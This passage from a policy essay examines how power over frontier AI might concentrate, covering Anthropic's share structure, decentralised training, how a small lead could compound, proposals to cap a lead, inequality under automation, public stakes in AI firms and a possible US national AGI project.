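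Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns that a company that controls access to computing power can decide whose models get to compete. A developer that rents all its computing power hardly qualifies as a centre of power in the strict sense of someone able to act without another's permission. In practice, each of the two has several suppliers, and any supplier that cut it off would lose a very large customer. The danger is greater for a new developer that depends on one cloud company and accounts for little of that company's sales.

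Some suppliers also own part of the developers they supply. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry a claim on profits but almost no votes. A company that owns part of a competitor has less reason to compete hard, because it gains less from taking the competitor's customers. Counting Google and Anthropic as one firm in Menlo's figures for API spending gives an upper limit on this effect, and lowers the effective number from 2.4 to 2.0. The true effect must be smaller, because Google owns only part of Anthropic and can't vote on how to run it.

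The people who can vote are very few. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, sets out five kinds of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, among others | Together never more than 49.9% | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1%, in a single share | No |
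| T | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders' single share, however many shares they buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that when most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the split in the public's votes. Their control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake in Anthropic, but doing so wouldn't reduce their control.

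The trust is meant to check this. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and come from fields such as national security and public policy. One is Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trust elects most of the directors, and the founders' share determines the rest. In late October the trust had four members and one empty seat, so eleven people chose the board of a company that receives more than half of business API spending. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which makes it weaker than it first appears.

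How control is divided within a company doesn't change the number of centres of power among developers, but it does change the public's share. A company controlled by seven founders is one centre, as is a company with a million equal shareholders. Buying Anthropic stock gives people part of the profits but no influence over what the company builds or whom it serves. A national project would at least answer to officials whom voters can remove, although whether voters could really control it is a separate question. The founders of one company, however, have no authority over the other developers.

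### Could small groups train their own models?

Developers usually train a large model on chips placed close together, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. If people could train one over the ordinary internet, small groups might pool their machines and enter the market without building a giant data centre.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between two terms that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company spreads a training run over several of its own sites. In decentralised training, many contributors use their own chips and nobody is in overall charge. Both have become easier because newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model on part of the data and combine results with the other sites only occasionally, which can cut communication by a factor of up to 500. In one run over the internet,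 the copies synchronised only every 38 minutes.

By mid-2025, start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. The models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, but the start-ups mainly wanted to show that training this way was possible.

The new methods reduce communication but not computation, which makes up much of the fixed cost. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to keep their lead, partly because those companies can adopt any improvement that the small groups discover. They also estimated that the main start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. At $15 billion a year, Anthropic would pay xAI that much in rent in three and a half days.

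Volunteers can assemble a lot of hardware for free. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on home computers, reached 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, but those chips were much weaker than the ones in AI data centres and did a different kind of work. Decentralised training probably won't add another frontier developer, but volunteer groups could supply open-weight models behind the frontier if the current makers stopped publishing them. They may also do well at adapting existing models, which needs less communication between computers than training new ones.

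### How a few months can become a large gap

Even in a market with three or four developers, one could become dominant. In June 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in *Could a company overpower nations?* that this might happen even if the leader stays the same number of months ahead. The leading companies were then only a few months apart. But if AI systems take over AI research and speed it up enormously, each month will bring far more progress, and a lead of the same number of months will be a much larger lead in ability. The leader's AI might then become so much better than everyone else's that neither rival systems nor ordinary institutions could defend against it.

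If ability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's models are 2^(L/D) times as able as the follower's.

| Ability doubles every | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A company three months ahead of its rivals would have a small advantage if AI ability doubled every year. If ability doubled every month, the same three-month lead would make its AI eight times as capable as theirs.

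"Eight times as able" is hard to interpret because ability has no natural unit. It could mean that the AI does eight times as much research per day, which would be a very large advantage, or that its score reflects eight times as much training compute, which might be a modest one. The table outlines Cotra's argument but doesn't show when a lead becomes decisive.

If both companies move along the same path, the second reaches every level three months after the first, however steep the path is. A lot therefore depends on whether the leader can use those three months to gain a lasting advantage, such as by securing most of the available chips or, in the worst case, by using force. If progress levels off before that happens, the follower catches up and the lead mostly disappears. Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on how fast progress becomes.

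### How close the leaders are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years when Cotra wrote in June. Revenue since then fits that pattern. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing by about 47 per cent a quarter and OpenAI's by nearly 50 per cent. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year, which looked like the start of a runaway lead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

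Revenue is a poor guide to ability, and all such comparisons rest on models that the companies have released. Cotra's argument depends on the gap between the models they use internally, which outsiders can't measure. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have models far more powerful than those they sell, so the internal gap could be much larger or smaller than the public one.

The companies intend to have AI improve AI. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1, this is the company's core business plan. Anthropic calls it "closing the loop" and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. The S-1 is better evidence of where the money is going than of how fast research has become, but it does show that a leading developer is working towards the condition on which Cotra's argument depends.

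A single company can already progress quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September and a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 30 September. On a test of difficult software engineering, Sol matched Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task. One pair of products doesn't establish a trend, but it gives some idea of how much can change during a three-month lead.

### What could close a lead

Theft would close the gap with the leader fastest. Someone who copied the leader's newest model would immediately have an equally good model, but would still need chips to run it. A Chinese thief, for instance, would have only a small share of the world's compute and could run far fewer copies. The leader would also keep improving its own version, and if that version doubled in quality every month, a three-month-old copy would be eight times behind. Hadshar and Davidson think a national project would be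 harder to steal from than a company but would also give thieves a stronger motive, and they don't know which effect would be larger.

Imitation is slower but legal in many forms. Rivals can hire the leader's researchers, read its papers and train their models on the outputs of its products. Meta tried hiring on a large scale in 2025, offering top researchers enormous pay. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up, so this approach evidently takes time to work. If a leader kept its best model to itself, rivals couldn't train on that model's outputs just when the gap was growing fastest.

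The shortage of chips is another constraint, because automated AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. For ability to double every month, most of the improvement would have to come from better algorithms, which the researchers would have to find using a stock of chips that barely changes from month to month. This is a good reason to doubt the bottom row of the table, although nobody knows how much progress automated researchers could make with a fixed number of chips.

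A shortage of AI chips slows the leader, but it doesn't necessarily help the followers. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and a company with fast-growing revenue can outbid the others. The Colossus deal moved a large data centre from a developer with less demand for its models to one with more. Google is the main exception, because it owns so many chips that it could give its AI division a much larger share if the division fell behind, without outbidding anyone.

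### Proposals to cap a lead

Cotra would require AI companies to sell to anyone every model that they use internally. Rivals could then use the leader's best AI for their own research, so no single company would keep the benefit of using AI to improve AI. A company that considered a model too dangerous to sell would face an awkward choice, because it could not use the model internally either. This restriction might be an advantage, since a model that is unsafe to release may also be unsafe to use for designing its successor.

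The rule would also need to cover price and quantity. Otherwise, a leading developer could comply by offering its best model at a price nobody would pay, or by selling access to a thousand copies while running a million for itself. Requiring developers to sell every internal model to everybody would also prevent programs like Project Glasswing from giving defenders a head start, unless the law allowed a list of approved buyers.

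Hadshar and Davidson propose cheap access to models nearly as good as the best. This avoids part of the problem, since the most dangerous model stays private, but its effect depends on how close those models are to the best. If the law set the lag at three months, the best private model would be 1.2 times as capable as the public one when ability doubles yearly and eight times as capable when it doubles monthly. The law should therefore limit the gap in ability rather than the lag in time.

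Their other proposal would require the leader to sell rival developers the weights (the trained parameters) of any model that took ten times less effective compute to train than its best one. Effective compute is computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that halves the computation needed counts the same as twice as many chips. Because the limit is a multiple, the lead it allows, measured in months, shrinks as progress gets faster. If chips and algorithms together raise effective compute about twelvefold a year, a rough figure for recent years, the leader would have to sell models once they were about eleven months old. If effective compute doubled every month, it would have to sell them at a little over three months.

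However, a limit of ten times is loose. At the present pace it would hardly ever apply, because the main rivals are already less than eleven months behind. If ability is measured in effective compute, it also would not apply in the table's most alarming case for a three-month lead, where the leader is eight times ahead. A limit of two or three times would keep rivals closer, but it would take away more of the reward for getting ahead. Each sale would also create another place from which thieves could steal the model, but rivals would no longer have to pay for every stage of training themselves, which would lower the fixed cost of staying in the market and leave room for more developers.

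Outside oversight limits what a leading developer can do with its advantage but doesn't reduce the advantage. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that outsiders should have significant insight into how the leading project trains and uses its AI, so that it can't seek influence by illegitimate means. Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. Developers may accept some of this oversight voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators inside the company, but it will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

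Hadshar and Davidson believe that measures like these, if governments implemented them well, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely, though the leader would still be hugely powerful. Implementing them well would be hard, because Cotra's rules require a third party to verify compliance, and that party would have to understand systems that only a few companies know how to build. Having several developers helps, since a rival's engineers know what to look for and have a motive to report it. But all of these measures require the government to intervene in companies' decisions about their most valuable product, so with lighter regulation, the spread of power depends more on whether the leaders happen to stay close together.

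A government could instead try to keep several companies at the same level of ability. Cotra is not enthusiastic about this, because it would be hard to engineer precisely and it conflicts with safety. A company with rivals right behind it has less time to make sure that its AI does what people intend and stays under control. It can stop for three months to investigate a worrying result and still be in front if it is six months ahead, but not if it is two weeks ahead. Hadshar and Davidson are more hopeful, partly because companies would also compete to look safe where customers can tell the difference.

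Cotra's own rule on selling internal models has some of the same problem. If rivals can buy the leader's best AI and use it for their research, they will stay close behind, and the leader will have less time to spare for safety. Her rule on obedience to the law doesn't have this drawback, because it lets a company keep its lead, but it relies entirely on checks being good enough to stop anyone from turning that lead into power over other people.

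## Economic inequality with several developers

Even if several developers stay close in capability and none can dominate the others, most people could end up with a small share of what AI produces. Barnett and Scher raise this as the first of their two doubts about the light-touch regime, but they don't model how it would happen.

AI can make incomes less equal in three ways. A company with few rivals has market power, so it can charge customers well above its costs. Automation can lower the labour share, which is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital such as machines, software and buildings. And a few people may own most of that capital and so receive most of the income from it. Having more developers reduces profit from market power, but it does little directly to change the labour share or who owns capital.

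### How much competition can give back

Suppose a country's income is 100 a year. Workers earn 60, owners of capital earn an ordinary return of 30, and the remaining 10 is the extra profit of an AI monopoly. If rivals enter and compete that profit away, prices fall and buyers gain 10. If workers do 60 per cent of the buying, they get 6 of that 10.

If automation cuts the labour share from 60 to 30 per cent while total income stays at 100, 30 moves from workers to owners, five times what workers regained through competition. Much of that 30 may never pass through an AI company. If a bank replaces half its clerks with cheap AI, the savings go first to the bank's shareholders, whether the bank had one AI supplier to choose from or ten.

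Total income would probably grow, and growth can make up for a smaller share:

| National income | Labour share | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 |

Workers break even if income doubles. If it triples, workers have one and a half times what they started with, but owners have more than five times. The result in the last row might be welcome for its effect on living standards, but it gives reason to worry about the spread of power.

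### When automation raises wages

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a list of tasks, and assume that firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In the simplest version, firms spend the same amount on every task, so labour's share of income is the fraction of tasks that people do. If people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over 30 of them, labour's share falls from 60 to 30 per cent.

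Wages can still rise. Automation makes goods cheaper, so people buy more of them, and firms need more workers for the tasks machines can't do. New kinds of work also appear. If there are 20 new tasks and people are better than machines at all of them, people do 50 tasks out of 120, and the labour share recovers to about 42 per cent. Workers do worst with what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so technologies, which are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, so workers lose their jobs and the economy hardly gets any richer.

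Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have applied this kind of model to AGI. In their version, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. As long as some tasks are too hard for machines, extra capital makes the people who do them more valuable, and if there are always enough harder tasks, wages can rise forever. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse. Wages may also fall well before that if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain.

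Competition between developers can make automation happen sooner. In the earlier example of AI sellers, a lone seller charged 60 for a unit of AI work and three competing sellers charged 40. A worker who does the same work for 55 would keep the job under the monopoly but lose it under competition. A public project that sold at its cost of 20 would displace even more people.

This is the kind of argument Barnett and Scher's doubt would need, but it isn't very strong. When AI that costs 20 to supply replaces work that costs 55, the economy gains 35, and a government could compensate the worker out of that gain and leave everyone better off. A monopoly also protects the worker only for a while. Once the cost of supplying AI falls to 2, the monopolist charges 51, and the worker loses the job because the AI is now cheaper than the 55 the work costs.

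### Trammell and Patel on full automation

The best-known recent argument that AI will make inequality extreme is *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that, without strong redistribution or shocks such as wars, inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

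Their reason is that workers and capital have so far been gross complements, meaning that when capital becomes more plentiful, a larger share of income goes to workers. Extra machines are worth little without people to run them, so when the rich accumulate more machines, returns fall and wages rise. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. The share of income going to capital in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

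If robots and AI can do all the work, adding a machine no longer requires adding a worker. Capital and labour become gross substitutes, so as capital accumulates, workers' share of income shrinks and capital's share approaches 100 per cent. Income then becomes about as unequal as the ownership of capital, which is far more unequal than income is today.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all wealth earned the same return after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. They expect a higher figure because the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly ordinary houses, which have little to do with automation. Their illustrative figure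 for income after full automation is 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

After that, differences in saving would make wealth more unequal, and faster growth would make each difference matter more. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, but one saves 80 per cent of its investment income and the other saves 40 per cent. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, their fortunes grow by 4 and 2 per cent a year, and after 20 years the first family is about 1.5 times as rich as the second. If capital earns 50 per cent, their fortunes grow by 40 and 20 per cent, and the first family ends up about 22 times as rich. With full automation, the family that fell behind could no longer hope to catch up by working.

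The argument is about owners of capital in general, so it works the same way with one AI developer or fifty.

This argument depends heavily on automation being complete. People may still want human teachers, carers and musicians, however good the machines are, and might spend increasing amounts on them as everything else gets cheaper. Trammell and Patel accept that if labour remains a bottleneck for some important goods and services, labour's share of income could even rise. They find full automation hard to rule out because it would be so valuable. That is a reason to expect companies to attempt it, but it doesn't show that customers will accept a machine for every purpose.

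Another reply is that even a tiny share of an enormous economy might provide a good living. This is a fair point about poverty, but only for people who have a share. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and if their wages disappeared they would depend entirely on what others chose to give them.

Rich people might also give their money away, as Anthropic's founders have pledged to do with most of theirs. Trammell and Patel would answer that as some people give away or spend their wealth, those who save most will hold an ever larger share. Foundations can save too. US law requires them to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if those assets were earning several times as much.

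That leaves the remedy Trammell and Patel recommend, which is high, progressive taxes on capital, and especially on large inheritances. In one respect this would be easier than taxing people now, since a government wouldn't have to worry about discouraging work. But capital can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. So the tax would need international agreement, just when a country that refused to join could outgrow all the others. Trammell and Patel say they see no obvious solution.

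### Jobs and pay so far

The 2025 and 2026 statistics show nothing close to full automation, but several studies have looked for early signs of a shift away from labour.

The largest number comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report's researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment and compared it with actual employment. The trend leads to about 33.4 million jobs, but there are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the shortfall comes from firms not hiring workers rather than laying them off.

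The estimated shortfall is reliable only if the old trend would have continued. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. This comparison is better evidence that AI plays a part, though the industries that use AI most may also have over-hired most.

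New graduates also seem to be struggling. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found lower pay but no detectable loss of jobs in occupations that use AI heavily. Edlich and Slok, who work for the asset manager Apollo, sorted 321 occupations by how much they use AI, based on records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. They then compared how pay and employment changed in the heavy-use occupations and the others from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in the heavy-use occupations. They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year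 across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, and suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

In that study, the lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most and top earners lost nothing measurable, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of office jobs. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown may be a return to normal. Records from one company's chatbot are also an imperfect guide to who uses AI. Still, the studies don't directly contradict one another, because firms can stop recruiting juniors long before total employment in an occupation noticeably changes.

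Together, these studies make it fairly likely that AI has begun to hurt some workers, particularly those at the start of their careers. They are much weaker evidence about the labour share, which none of them measures. A loss of $28 billion is a small fraction of 1 per cent of what Americans earn from work. Several companies were competing throughout the period, so the studies can't show whether workers would have done better or worse with a single developer.

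### Who owns the shares

The ownership figures are clearer. According to Trammell and Patel, 42 per cent of Americans held no shares in 2022, either directly or through a fund, and the Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares was well over 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that one person owns everything.

Shares in private companies are even more concentrated, and these companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel think that share has grown because more of a modern company's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge, so small investors won't pay as much for the shares as large investors who can investigate. They note that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in xAI but an American saving for retirement can't. The blogger betterthanrandom adds in *Let them eat Nvidia chips* that the number of companies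 going public fell significantly after 2021.

Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, but only in October 2026, after its founders, employees and private backers had captured its earlier growth in value. OpenAI was valued at $850 billion in June (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Later in the year it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, an increase of $400 billion that went only to people with shares.

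*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, treats such valuations as a transfer of wealth from the people and small businesses that use AI to the owners of AI companies. It counts 86 AI billionaires worldwide. "Transfer" is too strong, since a valuation is mostly a bet on future profits, and OpenAI is still losing money. But the valuations show that investors expect very large profits from AI even though several companies are competing to sell it.

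### From wealth to political power

Rich people can turn money into political power by paying for campaigns. According to 杨, in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金*, Senator Bernie Sanders alleges that any member of Congress who begins to discuss sensible AI regulation will face a flood of hostile ads backed by the industry's unlimited funds. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but this use of money is common in politics. Having several developers helps only where their interests differ. They may lobby against one another over safety rules or government contracts, but they all gain from low taxes on capital, so their spending on that issue supports the same side.

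Wealth can also change whom the state depends on for revenue. Suppose, in the example with a national income of 100, that a government taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 15. Most governments tax capital more lightly, partly because it can move abroad. The government collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners. After automation cuts the labour share to 30 per cent, it collects 9 from workers and 10.5 from owners. Its revenue has fallen from 24 to 19.5, and workers now pay less than half of it instead of three quarters. To get back to 24 without raising the tax on wages, it would have to raise the tax on capital to more than 21 per cent, against the wishes of the owners, who now provide most of its revenue.

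If AI does most of the work, governments and companies might lose a reason to invest in people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse in some oil-rich countries. A ruler who lives off oil doesn't need a healthy, educated population to tax, so has less reason to provide schools and hospitals or to listen to the public.

Norway is a well-known exception to the analogy. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. Voters there could remove a government that kept the money for itself. But the countries that would get rich from AI first differ a good deal in how well voters control their governments, and they would have to adapt faster than Norway did.

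Trammell and Patel consider a similar worry, that democracy spread because industrialisation gave organised workers economic power, and that it may fade when workers lose that power. They think democracy could survive, because people can also have power through their ability to destroy things, and AI may spread that ability even as it removes the need for workers. This is an uncomfortable basis for democracy, since the same ability would let small groups threaten everyone else. They admit that no one should expect democracy to last by default.

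Rose Hadshar has described how a rich few could come to rule in practice without a coup, through steps that could all be legal. The owners of AI pay for campaigns and think tanks, officials come to rely on their systems for advice and for running public services, and the government becomes too dependent on their companies to risk their leaving. Elections continue, but voters have less and less influence over what happens afterwards. Having several developers makes it less likely that one person rules alone, and owners who fall out with one another may need public support, but it doesn't by itself bring anyone else into the ruling group.

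### Would a national project share more?

A national project would have no private shareholders, so the public could in principle receive everything it earned. In the example of AI sellers, which gives a rough comparison, three companies earned 1,200 in total and left their users a surplus of 1,800. Suppose the government taxes profits at 21 per cent, the US federal rate, and any public stake receives its share of the rest.

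| Arrangement | Users' surplus | Government receives | Private owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, taxed | 1,800 | 252 | 948 |
| The same, with a 5% public stake | 1,800 | 299 | 901 |
| The same, with a 50% public stake | 1,800 | 726 | 474 |
| National project charging the monopoly price | 800 | 1,600 | 0 |
| National project selling at cost | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |

By this count, users and government together receive 2,400 under a national project even if it charges the monopoly price, compared with 2,052 under three ordinarily taxed companies. A 50 per cent public stake in competing companies does slightly better, at 2,526. But the table leaves out the cost of training, which three companies would pay three times. If training costs 300, the figure for the 50 per cent stake falls to about 1,982, while the monopoly-price project falls only to 2,100.

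The column for users includes many firms. If they use cheap AI to replace workers, part of their surplus goes to their shareholders. A national project that sold at cost would therefore do nothing to stop the labour share from falling, and might make it fall faster. One that charged 60 would in effect tax automation, and could pay the proceeds to everyone. In both cases only the AI developer would be nationally owned, and the banks, factories and shops that gained from automation would still belong to their existing owners.

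Money that the government receives also reaches the public only if the government passes it on, which makes the intelligence curse an argument against centralising. A state that owns the only developer collects revenue directly, much as an oil state does, without needing the agreement of workers or investors. If it taxed several companies instead, it would have to get the money from people who can object, sue and fund the opposition. Owning the only developer would also give the state control of the technology, and the effect of that control on power within the country matters more than the revenue.

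Trammell and Patel describe the same trade-off for capital as a whole. They write that if only efficiency mattered, a fully automated society might as well have the state own all capital and share the income equally. The main reason they see for keeping private property is to keep power widely spread, which would require people to own capital themselves, not just receive payments from its owners.

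### Public stakes in private companies

A government can take a share of AI profits without merging the developers. In June 2026, American politicians from both ends of the political spectrum proposed something similar.

Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, goes furthest. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill covers AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business so that the public got a stake in it. Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and that paying out 5 per cent of it each year would give every American more than $1,000.

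Five per cent of $7 trillion is indeed $350 billion, but that is only a little over 1 per cent of US national income, while automation in the example moved 30 per cent of national income from workers to owners. A company that is losing money, as OpenAI is, can't pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell some of its shares each year and rely on the rest rising in value. If AI companies grow as much as their investors expect, the payments would grow too.

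The bill would also change who controls the companies. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, the Senate would confirm them, and they would vote the fund's shares. According to 杨, the government would have equal representation on each company's board and could block decisions that harm the public. This would give the public the veto that ordinary shareholders in Anthropic lack. It would also let the same seven people block decisions at every large developer in the country, a step towards centralised control even though the companies would remain separate.

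Competition might also weaken, because a fund that owns half of every developer gains nothing when one takes customers from another, and loses when a price war cuts all their profits. The commissioners might still push for low prices, because the law would require them to act in the public interest, but their fund would be smaller if they did.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the leading AI companies to give public funds a much smaller stake, 5 per cent of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). If this covered the same companies as Sanders's bill, at the same values, the fund would be worth $700 billion and could pay each American about $100 a year. A 5 per cent stake would barely affect control or competition. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that taxes on AI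 companies could pay for a universal basic income, according to Quartz.

President Trump took up the idea of a public share on 5 June, in vaguer terms, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Trump had already taken federal stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in IBM, but Stan pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public equity in AI companies. Vice President Vance later said that Trump supported a public stake but preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). Pre-distribution usually means giving people assets or better-paid work so that the state has less to redistribute later.

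All of these were still proposals in early July. Anthropic's October filing set no class of shares aside for the government.

Critics on the left and right object to public ownership for similar reasons. Schneier on Security warns that it would tie the public interest to the companies' profits and share prices. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, fears the government would never let the companies fail. Both concerns grow with the size of the stake. A government that relied on AI dividends would lose money by regulating the companies that paid them. With a national project, it would own the entire business it was supposed to regulate.

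A public stake in AI developers also pays least when competition among them is strongest. If rivals drive the price of AI down to cost, the developers and the public fund earn little, and the gains go to the firms that use AI and to their customers. A tax on all capital income would reach those firms too, which is a good reason to prefer it, although capital can move abroad to avoid it.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, thinks governments should put jobs ahead of cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend AI revenue on creating jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. Being able to leave also gives workers some power over their employer, which people living on a dividend don't have over the fund that pays it. The plan could work with several developers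 or one national project, as long as there is enough AI revenue to tax and the government wants to spend it this way.

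## What a national project would do to power within a country

How much a national project would change the spread of power within a country depends on how closely the president could direct it and whether anyone else could stop it.

### What a national project would consist of

The best-known proposal is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The researchers might not become government employees, because he thinks a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government is more likely. Its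 relationship with the Defense Department would be much like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He offers this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane option.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was less specific in its 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, The Washington Times (2024) reported. According to MeriTalk, it also wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX rating", the top priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders first. None of this requires a merger, so five frontier developers could each hold a contract and remain separate companies.

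If chips were scarce enough, giving a national project top priority for them could still leave it as the only project. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government might use it to take so much of the chip supply that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether a president could do this without involving Congress or the courts is disputed.

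The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is not a national project in this sense, although officials compared it with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme (McKenzie, 2025). The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for researchers to train models on federal scientific data and automate experiments, starting with at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. The department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). Companies can join as partners, but the order doesn't merge them or restrict the models they train for themselves.

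The order is an example of how oversight can work when a president sets up a programme alone. It requires the energy secretary to report on the programme to the president every year, but it creates no duty to report to Congress.

### How a merger changes who holds power

A merged developer would have the chips, staff and models of all the companies it replaced. If it combined the five best-equipped American developers, one director could put about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute to a single use.

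A national project would also leave fewer outside experts able to object. Hadshar and Davidson point out in their Forethought essay that rival developers have both the knowledge to recognise malpractice and a reason to expose it. Google's engineers understand OpenAI's work well enough to doubt a suspicious claim about it, and Google gains customers if they are right. In a national project, the engineers from both companies would be colleagues, and they would find it harder to resign. An engineer who objects to an order at OpenAI can go to Anthropic, but someone who left the only project would have to leave the field.

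Security would make this worse. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 study of how to set up and protect a national project, says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner expects that keeping spies out will take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom for researchers to leave. The same measures would make it harder for staff to warn the public about their own managers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a protected channel for dissent, in which a representative speaks for objectors so they can stay anonymous. This would help if the project's leaders were careless, but it would help less if they were deliberately doing wrong, unless the complaint also reached someone outside the project.

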